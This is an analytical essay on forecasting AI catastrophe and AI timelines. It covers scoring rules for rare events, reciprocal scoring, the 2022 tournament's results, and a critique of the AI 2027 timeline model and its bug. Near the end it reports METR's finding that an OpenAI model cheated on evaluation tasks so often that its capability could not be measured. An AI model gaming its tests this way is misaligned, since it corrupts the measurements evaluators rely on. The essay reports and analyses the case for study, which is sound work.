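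$$\text{mean} \approx \int_0^e \left(p\ln\frac{p}{e} + e - p\right)dp = \frac{e^2}{4}, \qquad \text{variance} \approx \int_0^e p\left(\ln\frac{p}{e}\right)^2 dp = \frac{e^2}{4}$$

F has about a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected total lead is 1.645 times its standard deviation. This takes $N \approx 10.8/e^2$ questions, or roughly 110,000. For the Brier score, the mean is $e^3/3$ and the variance is $e^4/3$, so about 80,000 questions are enough. These counts are about a thousand times smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the log score and about ten million times smaller than their figure for the Brier score.

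Of these questions, 99 out of 100 can't distinguish F from G. If the organiser uses only questions with true probabilities below 1%, around 1,000 are enough under either rule, because G says 1% on all of them. G's forecasts therefore imply that about ten of the events will happen, when on average only about five will.

The calculation is rough because it treats the total lead as a bell curve, although the lead depends on only about five rare events. Counting those events more exactly puts F's chance of being ahead after 110,000 questions closer to 93% than 95%. A test on the scale of a large research project could still expose G.

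Seismologists already collect forecasts on this scale. They divide a region into squares a tenth of a degree wide and ask each forecaster for the expected number of earthquakes in every square, which yields thousands of low-probability questions at once. Organisers need to choose the questions before they know the outcomes. If they examine only the disasters that happened, whoever always predicts disaster will look best. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), named after this problem, adds that the media may pay too much attention to less skilled forecasters who tend to make extreme predictions.

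Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds. The number of questions needed to detect a floor on a forecaster's probabilities rises steeply as the floor falls. If a forecaster never goes below 1 in 10,000, detecting this takes about 1.1 billion ordinary questions, or 110,000 questions about events whose true probabilities are below the floor. Real forecasters also disagree about ordinary events, and those disagreements will outweigh the floor's effect on their scores unless someone scores the rare events separately.

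The bigger difficulty is that no test of this kind can cover extinction itself, because there aren't enough comparable questions. About a hundred independent ones would be fairly informative about which median from the 2022 tournament is closer, the AI experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. If each event had a 3% chance, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the hundred happened, compared with 68% if each had a 0.38% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the lack of comparable questions with a forecaster who has called elections very accurately and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They wouldn't change their minds about aliens, because skill at forecasting elections gives no reason to expect skill at forecasting alien landings. I find this argument much more convincing than the one from sample size.

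### Why low forecasts score well until something happens

Rare events can also mislead people in the opposite direction from the one Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. If each of a series of independent dangers has a true probability of 1%, one forecaster might correctly say 1% every time while another says 0.01%. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 50 dangers occurs, and in that case the second forecaster has the better score under both rules despite being wrong by a factor of 100. Under the log score, the first danger to occur erases a lead built up over about 460 questions on which nothing happened.

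Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves a version of this for forecasts that give a range or an extreme threshold, such as the loss a bank should exceed on only 2.5% of days. He shows that the sample size is effectively the number of times an outcome falls beyond a forecast, however many forecasts people have made. A year of trading, about 250 days, contains around six such days. When there are very few of them, a standard test for comparing forecasters tends to favour the less cautious one, whichever is better. In Coelho's data on seven stock indices, 18.4% of the statistically significant results that favoured the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious model.

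Better scoring rules can't fully solve this. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a proof that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution of a quantity such as rainfall from one that is wrong only about the extremes. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) argues that the difficulty extends beyond extremes. Data can't separate two models that differ only about an event unlikely to occur even once in the sample.

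A forecaster's good score over a few years without a catastrophe is weak evidence for a low estimate of catastrophic risk or against a high one.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, which allows forecasts to be scored before the outcome is known. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to look hard for the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

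Other outcomes are also stable. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, all do a quick web search and say 100 million, or all say zero without doing any work. Once they have settled on an answer, none of them gains by changing it alone. The low-effort outcomes are no longer stable if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always works hard and they all believe that hard work leads to the same answer.

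A formal model in the paper describes the forecaster's goal as maximising

$$U = -\alpha(f-\theta)^2 - \pi(f-\bar f)^2 - C(e)$$

$f$ is the forecast, $\theta$ the true answer, $\bar f$ the average of everyone's forecasts, and $C(e)$ the cost of effort $e$. $\alpha$ measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and $\pi$ is the size of the prize. Each forecaster sees a noisy signal of the truth and does best by reporting that signal. More effort makes the signal more precise.

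The weak point is the assumption that the signals are centred on $\theta$. If they are centred on $\theta + b$, where $b$ is a bias that all the forecasters share, the forecasters will converge on $\theta + b$ and still collect the prize. Working harder will only bring them closer together around the wrong answer. Careful people are likely to discover a shared bias when they have plenty of evidence, but there may be little evidence to reveal one in forecasts of AI extinction.

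Karger and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases. The outcomes were known within four weeks. People paid for matching a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as people paid under ordinary scoring, and both groups were more accurate than a group whose prizes didn't depend on accuracy. On a second measure, which used the whole range each person gave, the people paid under ordinary scoring did slightly better.

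This comparison and the forecasts of Covid-19 policy effects came from separate studies, though Narayanan and Kapoor's summary gives the impression that they were one. Nobody could score the Covid-19 forecasts directly, because most of the policies never took effect as specified. Unlike extinction forecasts, the comparison had a target with a direct link to reality, because the superforecasters who supplied it were themselves competing for a prize under ordinary scoring.

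The policy study shows that forecasters can agree with each other and still be wrong. In August 2020, two independent teams of proven forecasters ranked 13 policies, or bundles of policies, by how many American lives they would save, and their rankings were very similar. But the forecasters' pooled median for total US Covid-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and by the end of September that year there had been almost 317,000. The rankings could still have been useful, and later research supported some of them.

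Some people nevertheless treat skill at predicting other people's forecasts as a reason to trust low estimates of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) needed a probability of biological catastrophe and preferred the superforecasters' figures to the experts', partly because people with lower estimates had been better at predicting what others would forecast. Another reason was both groups' records on other questions, although the author described that evidence as scant. Skill at predicting other forecasters could be a sign of good judgment, but it could equally come from knowing what most forecasters believe.

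Supporters of the method have been fairly modest about what it can do. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, and proposes reciprocal scoring as a supplement. They concede that the gains in information might be small and limited to the next one to five years, but argue that even this could save a huge number of lives.

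### What the 2022 forecasters got right and wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

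| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the whole set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' figures as under the superforecasters'. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so it is probably better to count them as one large surprise than as four.

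Superforecasters did better on green technology, where both groups had been too optimistic. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. In these examples superforecasters expected slower change than experts did, which made them more accurate about hydrogen but less accurate about AI. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. This weakens the argument Narayanan and Kapoor made in 2024 that anyone who insists on using estimates of catastrophe should prefer those of superforecasters because of their general skill.

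The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters easily beat educated members of the public but did not beat two simple procedures, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says these procedures did well partly because many questions concerned improbable events that then didn't happen. In such cases, low forecasts look good whether or not the probabilities were right. Taking the median of many forecasts made them much more accurate, but there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend.

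Most importantly for AI risk, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. Knowing which participants were most accurate therefore doesn't help anyone choose between high and low estimates. Forecasting skill could still matter for predicting catastrophe, because thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill and the study could easily have missed a modest correlation. But anyone who argues that we should accept lower (or higher) estimates because better forecasters hold them needs evidence from outside this study.

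In 2026 the institute added that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating AI progress. If so, some experts are probably underestimating the danger too. Suppose someone considers only two possibilities, slow progress and rapid progress, and gives a 2% chance of catastrophe in the first case and 10% in the second, like the medians of the institute's expert panel. If she raises her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, her total probability of catastrophe should rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. But a mistake about test scores gives her no reason to change the 10% itself, which depends on whether people can control very capable systems. She might have been too pessimistic about that even though she underestimated the pace of progress.

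An earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect the two kinds of forecast directly. It brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. If a sceptic says in advance that a particular result would raise her estimate from 0.12% to 1%, and that result occurs, others can at least check whether she changes her estimate.

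## How a timeline model turns judgments into dates

A forecast date for advanced AI can prove right or wrong within a few years, and some dates come with a calculation that anyone can rerun. The best-known calculation accompanied *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 story about a company that automates its own programming in early 2027 and has superhuman AI later that year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model, which estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder. This is an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer.

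The calculation uses little more than school algebra, but most of its inputs are judgments. The exact shape of a growth curve is one of the judgments with the least evidence behind it, yet it has some of the largest effects on the predicted date.

### Which inputs are measurements

The model starts from time horizons measured by METR, which timed skilled people on software tasks and then tested which tasks AI systems could complete. An 80% time horizon of 15 minutes means a system succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes. The horizons of successive AI systems lie near a straight line on a graph where every doubling takes up the same height. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* defends such a line as "a great place for a forecast to start".

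The simpler of the model's two versions extends this trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. It has eight main inputs.

| Input | Central value (80% range) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes (no range) | Measured: METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Chosen, from several measured trends |
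| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | Jurkovic: 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years). Lifland: 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Chosen |
| Chance that growth accelerates, stays steady or slows | Jurkovic: 40%, 50%, 10%. Lifland: 45%, 45%, 10% | Chosen |
| Shortening of each doubling if growth accelerates | 10% (no range) | Chosen |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Chosen, with price trends as a guide |
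| Lead of companies' internal systems over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Chosen |
| Speed-up of algorithmic research once superhuman coders exist | Jurkovic: 5.5 times (2 to 20). Lifland: 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | Chosen |

Horizons are in working time, so a one-month task takes 160 hours and a one-year task 2,000.

The doubling time is a judgment about measurements. METR had found a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, though the second figure was based on few data points. On another set of coding tasks it was 2.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic weighed these figures and chose 4.5 months. Someone who thought the recent speedup was temporary could have chosen 7 without ignoring any evidence.

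There is much less evidence for setting the threshold. Lifland thought an AI would need to handle real projects that take top engineers about six months. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work, and because the people METR timed were neither the very best engineers nor familiar with the code. Jurkovic pointed out that those people had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by METR's measure, so an AI might overtake human programmers at a horizon well below ten years. Lifland and Jurkovic had built a model together and had the same data, but their thresholds differed by a factor of 83.

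### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

If growth accelerates, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 10% less, or 4.05 months, and so on. With $T$ for the length of the first doubling, the time needed for $n$ doublings is

$$t_n = T + 0.9\,T + 0.9^2\,T + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}\,T = \frac{T\,(1-0.9^n)}{0.1}$$

As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds $T/0.1$, which is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The formula gives no sensible result for later dates. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) used it to calculate the horizon in 2030 and got a complex number.

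Getting from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 1.5 working months takes about 9.9 doublings, or 29 months. Now suppose the best AI of March 2025 had managed only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, which is too short for a person to do anything. It would have needed 36 more doublings but reached the threshold after about 45 months, only 16 months later. With a steady doubling time of 4.5 months, the same change would add more than 13 years. A Reddit user tried the nanosecond start in the full simulation, where only some runs accelerate. According to titotal, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

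Lifland answered that anyone who starts the model from a much shorter horizon should also lower the probability that growth is already accelerating. That is reasonable, and nobody intended the formula for horizons of nanoseconds. But nothing in the formula limits where it applies, so the modeller has to decide that.

The 10% matters more as the threshold rises. This table shows the months needed from a 15-minute start, without any speed-up of research.

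| Shortening of each doubling | To 1.5 working months | To 10 working years | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | After 90 months |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | After 45 months |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | After 30 months |

In April 2025 every accelerating run used exactly 10%. The critique by titotal called it "crazy" to include no uncertainty about such an influential number, and objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had given no reason for choosing it. Lifland had already added a range in an update before the critique appeared, and found that this moved the median by only about a month. The choice of figure can still change the date a lot, because lower figures give later dates and higher figures give earlier ones, and these changes can offset each other in the median.

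Lifland and Jurkovic gave reasons to expect some acceleration. Horizons had grown faster since 2024, and for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. The critic titotal took the 10% rule to mean that the longer step is "60% easier", but the figure should be about 40%, because the two steps are four or five doublings apart and 0.9 to that power is roughly 0.6. The critic also doubted that the comparison holds for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the argument is strongest for very long tasks, since going from 100 years to 1,000 probably requires few new skills. They withdrew another argument, about companies releasing their systems sooner after training, because titotal had shown that it implied slower growth.

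### A research speed-up and a bug

After choosing a curve, the model adds the effect of AI systems helping with AI research. It calculates how many months of progress are needed at the 2024 pace, then simulates that progress day by day at an increasing speed. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI speeds up only the algorithmic half.

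Let $m_0$ be the speed of algorithmic research at the start, $m_1$ its speed when superhuman coders arrive, and $x$ the share of the progress already made. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to use the formula on the left, but their code used the one on the right:

$$1+(m_0-1)\left(\frac{m_1-1}{m_0-1}\right)^{x} \qquad\qquad m_0\left(\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)^{x}$$

If research runs at 1.1 times its normal speed at the start and 8.5 times at the end, the intended formula gives 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. In a note added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic say the bug shifted the model's median by about nine months.

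Six months earlier, titotal had noticed a symptom of the problem. When run backwards, the code's formula implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic himself thought that AI tools had made algorithmic research only 3% to 30% faster. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that they hadn't had time to look closely at this part of the critique, and that the size of the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable. The intended formula never drops below 1, no matter how far back it is run, so checking the code's formula against the past would probably have led them to the bug.

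The speed-up has a large effect either way. With Jurkovic's central values, the accelerating curve needs about 33 months of progress at the 2024 pace, including the four months for cost and speed. The code shortened this to about 20 calendar months, and the intended formula gives about 23. The speed-up also applies to the runs with a steady doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic called these runs "exponential", although they too accelerate once AI helps with research. In their reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the write-up should have said this more clearly.

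The model then runs a Monte Carlo simulation on the ranges in the first table. In most of these ranges, including the one for doubling time, half the central value is as likely as twice that value. Varying only the doubling time across its range moves the arrival of Jurkovic's threshold on the accelerating curve from 16 months to 58. The median date in Lifland's runs was August 2027, and 80% of the runs fell between October 2025 and 2039.

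That interval doesn't account for possible errors in the 15 minutes or the 10%, because both were the same in every accelerating run. It also doesn't account for the chance that the real curve has a different shape. Lifland and Jurkovic knew that the model left things out, so they also published overall forecasts. Lifland's median was 2030, three years later than his median from this version of the model, and he supplied no calculation for the difference.

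### A curve fit and a graph from outside the model

Lifland put more weight on a second version of the model, called "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which the best system then scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the best human would score about 1.5. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the AI scores, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

By reading the code, titotal found that the simulation drew the date from a range each forecaster had supplied, not from the fitted curve. Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026. The first published version of *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* listed these ranges below the fit, and titotal corrected an earlier claim that it had left them out. The write-up also said that the fit probably overestimated progress slightly, which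 is a reason to expect later dates, yet Jurkovic's range is earlier than the fit's at both ends.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that forecasters should be free to adjust a fitted curve by judgment, and agreed to make it clearer that this had happened. Their position is defensible, but readers who saw the fit would naturally have overestimated how much the forecast depended on it.

The fit also depended on an assumed ceiling of about 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve levelled off near the scores that AI had already reached. Lifland and Kokotajlo rightly rejected that result, because METR's own solutions to the tasks score 1.0, which shows that higher scores are possible. The write-up had claimed that changing the ceiling hardly mattered, but the values behind this claim were all well above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5.

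In the model, seven gaps separate doing well on RE-Bench from replacing engineers, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed three factors, asked the AI system o3-mini to combine them, got a range of 0.8 to 45 months and wrote that "this seems roughly right so I'll go with that". He later found a mistake in his reasoning about the cost and speed gap, which he had put at 6.9 months. The corrected reasoning gives about 9 or 22 months, depending on which data he starts from.

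FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates for the same seven gaps. Its medians add up to 75 months of progress, compared with 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic. (Adding medians is only a rough guide to the simulated totals.) In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the company's forecasters endorse the method and say they like model-based forecasts "a lot more than vibe-based forecasts". Yet the same method gave them a median of 2032 and Jurkovic a median of 2027.

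The graph that many readers saw was not produced by either version of the model. It appeared in the story's explanation for predicting a superhuman coder in early 2027, and its curve rose through METR's data. According to the wiki page *AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, later published a version of the graph with a caption that called the line "AI 2027's prediction". According to the original graph, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph also left out the two oldest AI systems and showed the newest with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15.

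After titotal raised this, Lifland plotted simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and found that the published curve did not resemble them closely. He and Kokotajlo apologised and promised to correct it. The mistake matters because people had begun to check new AI systems against that curve, and a new point close to it seemed to support the model when it only matched a sketch.

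### Six curves through the same dots

Even a carefully drawn curve would not have been the only one to fit the data. In the most convincing part of the critique, titotal fitted two formulas to METR's 80% horizons. Both have three adjustable numbers and fit the past about equally well. In one, as in the model, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite before 2030. The other also accelerates, but more gently, and gives a horizon of a few months at that date.

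The comparison partly supports Lifland and Jurkovic, though titotal does not mention this. When their type of curve is fitted freely, the first doubling takes 4.6 months and each later doubling is 8.4% shorter than the last, close to the 4.5 months and 10% that they had chosen by judgment. So their curve was one of several compatible with the data before they added the research speed-up, which makes it steeper.

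The critique ends with six curves and the stories someone might tell to justify them.

| Story | Reaches 1.5 working months | Reaches 10 working years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Jurkovic's central values, with accelerating growth and the research speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
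| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth soon levels off | Never | Never |

These run from about a year after the critique to never, although titotal describes the earliest as less than a year away. The steepest of the six miss the older data and, as titotal says, count as fitting only if someone gives a reason to ignore those points. The table therefore makes the data look slightly less informative than they are. The two fitted formulas don't have this problem, and they already differ enough to make the point.

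Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their choice of function was "fairly arbitrary" and that ideally the model would include uncertainty about it. They found titotal's gentler curve less plausible than their own, assuming growth accelerates at all. They also said nobody could yet test every important part of such a model against data, and leaving those parts out would be worse. They may be right, but a reason to include an untested part isn't evidence that it is correct.

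### Is it mathiness?

The clearest fault, as just described, is that the data allowed other forms with very different answers. Lifland and Jurkovic were open about the choice between broad shapes, giving accelerating growth a probability of 40% or 45%. But they used only one accelerating curve, with one rate, where the data would have allowed many.

Most of the symbols have clear meanings near the starting point. METR can test a 15-minute horizon, but it had no ten-year tasks, and nobody could time a person on a task that takes 1,200 years. Lifland and Jurkovic's accelerating curve reaches an infinite horizon within four years, though they mention in a footnote that such a horizon may be impossible under METR's definition, as long as AI systems fail more often at longer tasks.

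The published code, which contained a bug, produced the model's distributions but not the RE-Bench fit, the publicised graph or the overall forecasts. The story's date didn't come from the code either, at least originally. Kokotajlo has explained that the team first chose 2027 because it was his median, which he had based partly on a crude early version of the second model. Later modelling and other evidence moved his median to 2028 before publication, but 2027 was still his single most likely year, and the team kept it.

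The April write-up's central claim was that all the forecasts gave "a substantial chance" of superhuman coding arriving in 2027, and after the critique Lifland and Kokotajlo still called it a serious possibility. There is a separate dispute about whether they should have warned readers more prominently about the role of judgment. The technical write-up was fairly open about its guesses, and the worst mismatch was between the model and the graph people used to publicise it. "Mathiness" seems a fair word for that graph and for the way the write-up displayed the RE-Bench fit, but too harsh for the whole forecast.

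The newsletter *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* applies the word to the whole forecast, though it attributes the term to cognitive scientists rather than Romer. It also repeats a calculation by Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI, who gave each of eight conditions for the *AI 2027* story a 5% chance and multiplied them to get 0.0000000039%. The multiplication is correct, but the newsletter offers no evidence for the 5%. At 50% each, the product would be 0.4%, and at 80% each it would be 17%. The calculation also treats the conditions as independent, although rapid AI progress would probably make several of them more likely together. Marcus's figure is given to more digits than the inputs in the table above, but has much less support than any of them.

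### Drawing the curves by hand

In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight asks what the mathematics adds to a forecast. A person can think hard and make up numbers, or think hard, make up a model and make up numbers to put into it. The second forecast is harder to argue with, but only because the mathematics separates the made-up numbers from the result.

According to dynomight, formal models are most useful when people understand the rules of a system but can't work out their combined effects. Scientists understand most of the physics of climate, for example, but nobody can track all the interactions in their head. Nobody knows the rules by which governments decide whether to acquire nuclear weapons, so dynomight would trust a good forecaster's intuition more than a simulation to predict how many countries will have them. The *AI 2027* model has no separate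 variables for money, data or new ideas, and mostly predicts how fast one line on a graph will rise.

This slightly understates the value of the model. The research speed-up describes a mechanism, and its effects compound in a way that is hard to estimate by eye. But that part of the model also contained the nine-month bug, and nobody had measured the speed-up's final size.

As an alternative, dynomight plotted METR's data, drew 50 plausible future curves on the same plot, and counted how many had reached each threshold by a given year. For one-month tasks, the median was 2032, and 94% of the curves reached the threshold by 2050. For ten-year tasks, the published median was late 2037, but only 54% of the curves reached the threshold by 2050.

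Those last two figures are inconsistent if the median covers all 50 curves. Only 27 curves reached ten years by 2050, so the 25th must have been among the last of those to do so. The published percentiles evidently leave out the curves that never reach ten years, and the median for all 50 would be after 2045. Some readers also objected that a person who has already drawn one very early curve will feel silly drawing ten more like it, even if they think early dates are quite likely. In reply, dynomight said that the drawing tool shows only one curve at a time to reduce this problem.

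The essay's best point is that a critic who shows the mathematics is flawed has not shown that AI systems' horizons will stop growing. A reader who accepts that one-year tasks are close to the threshold should expect a superhuman coder fairly soon unless the growth slows, whichever formula Lifland and Jurkovic used.

### The first year of data

The horizons did keep growing. In May 2026, about 12 to 14 months after the model's starting point, depending on the dates used, the best 80% horizon on METR's chart was 186 minutes. The next table shows the results of different assumptions when the starting horizon is 15 minutes.

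| Growth from 15 minutes | After 12 months | After 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 50 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 95 minutes | 130 minutes |
| Doubles every 3.5 months | 160 minutes | 240 minutes |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less | 115 minutes | 175 minutes |

The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime. Still, the result is about three times what the long-run trend would give, which is probably too large a difference for the change of tasks to explain. The seven-month pace had not returned, so Lifland and Jurkovic were right to give the recent trend more weight.

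The last row leaves out the research speed-up. Adding it with Jurkovic's central values gives very roughly 250 to 570 minutes under the formula in the code, which is too high, and 150 to 270 minutes under the intended formula. The corrected model therefore gives a more accurate horizon than the one people argued about in 2025. *AI 2027* also made predictions about other things, and when Lifland and Kokotajlo checked its 2025 predictions more broadly, they found that progress had been slower than they had forecast.

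None of this confirms the accelerating curve, because a steady doubling time of 3.5 months, which METR had already reported for the period since 2024, fits 186 minutes just as well. After two years the curves would still be close, at about 29 hours for steady growth and 38 for accelerating growth, and METR's measurements are hardly precise enough to tell them apart. The data will distinguish the curves only around the time when the forecast matters most. After three years, in the spring of 2028, steady growth gives about two working months and accelerating growth about five working years.

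A good first year also doesn't change how well justified the 10% shortening was in April 2025. A correct guess is a reason to take the curve more seriously from then on, but readers in 2025 had to decide what to believe before they could know whether the guess was right. The evidence at that point supported "growth is fast and may be getting faster" much better than it supported any formula for the acceleration.

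The one solid input has become less reliable. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that R&D World reported had cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but removed so much of the data on long tasks that the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

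The highest of the three figures is more than four doublings above the lowest. In a model that starts from the 50% horizon and doubles it every 4.5 months, the choice of how to count cheating would move the forecast date by about 20 months. METR wrote that it did not "consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement" of what the model can do.

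## Whether explicit numbers expose assumptions to criticism

The critic titotal could find the faults in *AI 2027*'s timeline model because Lifland and Jurkovic had published their ranges, reasons and code. A vague warning that AI might soon automate research would have given titotal nothing to check. Defenders of explicit numbers see this kind of scrutiny as the main reason to publish them. But it does little good unless critics find the mistakes that matter and forecasters then change their minds.

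### The case for made-up numbers

Scott Alexander defended the use of invented numbers on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2013. He had attended a class on probability where a student refused to estimate the chance that a computer would break down in a given month, because any figure would be invented. Alexander accepts that it would be, but argues that people who hear "5%" would still learn that breakdowns are unlikely, even if the true rate were 20%.

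That only shows that an invented number is better than saying nothing. Alexander also claims that calculating with invented numbers often works better than intuition, and his main example is a well-known puzzle about mammograms. In the usual version, 1% of the women who take the test have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. A woman who tests positive then has a 7.8% chance of cancer, but most doctors guess about 80%. If a doctor has forgotten the 1% and makes up a figure of 3%, the same calculation gives 20%. Even a made-up figure of 10% gives 48%, which is still closer to the correct answer than most doctors' intuitive guess.

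The doctor does well because her formula is a theorem and she has to guess only one of its three inputs. Lifland and Jurkovic had to guess most of their inputs and also the shape of the curve. One of Alexander's readers said that someone who multiplies ten or twenty invented probabilities may compound the errors and do worse than by guessing the answer directly. So the mammogram example supports rough calculations about well-understood problems much better than it supports timeline models.

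Alexander wanted made-up models mainly as a second opinion, because they go wrong in different ways from intuition. When readers complained that "5%" sounds as if it came from a technical manual, he agreed that people should label invented numbers as invented. Another reader thought anyone who invents numbers has a duty to show how changing them would change the conclusion. Someone else replied that such a rule would discourage people from using numbers at all.

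In a 2017 guide to reasoning transparency for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser advises writers to help readers judge how far an analysis should change their minds. He says writers should state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it, whether that is a careful reading of several studies or a vague memory of conversations. He recommends giving probabilities when they are worth the effort, partly because readers interpret words like "plausible" differently. One of his examples gives the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Readers can see from the robustness ratings that the 10% could easily change, which they couldn't tell from the number alone.

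Most of Muehlhauser's advice doesn't require numbers, and Hubinger stated a probability in his post on X without following any of it. The advice supports publishing reasons, with numbers as one part of them.

Lifland used the same idea to defend the *AI 2027* model. He called it the "least bad" timeline model available and said it was worth publishing despite its flaws because readers could see where the forecasters' dates came from, and other people could criticise the model and build on it. One reader objected that being better than its rivals doesn't make a forecast good. That is true, but it doesn't address Lifland's reasons for publishing. A model can be worth publishing for others to criticise even if it gives readers little reason to believe its date.

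### What changed after the critique

Lifland and Kokotajlo awarded titotal $500 under a scheme for people who find mistakes in their work. They apologised for the graph, withdrew one argument and accepted that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. They wrote at first that the critique was not strong enough to move their overall median much, but Lifland later added that the resulting changes might well do so.

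The critique did not prompt every later revision, because the first was already under way. An updated model appeared on the website in early June 2025, after titotal had written most of the article. Its median forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, compared with 2027 and 2028 in April, though it still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance that one would arrive by the end of 2027.

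In July, Lifland moved his personal median for AGI (AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work) from 2031 to 2033. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) attributes this to "corrections to our timelines model" and to "downlift", which presumably refers to METR's finding that month that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The change therefore reflected both corrected errors and new data, in unknown proportions.

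AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a much better breakdown for the model released in December 2025. It compares that model with the April one, using Lifland's central value for every input and assuming accelerating growth in both. The April model's date for a superhuman coder was January 2027, and the December model's was December 2031.

| Source of the five-year delay | Approximate size | Kind of change |
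|---|---|---|
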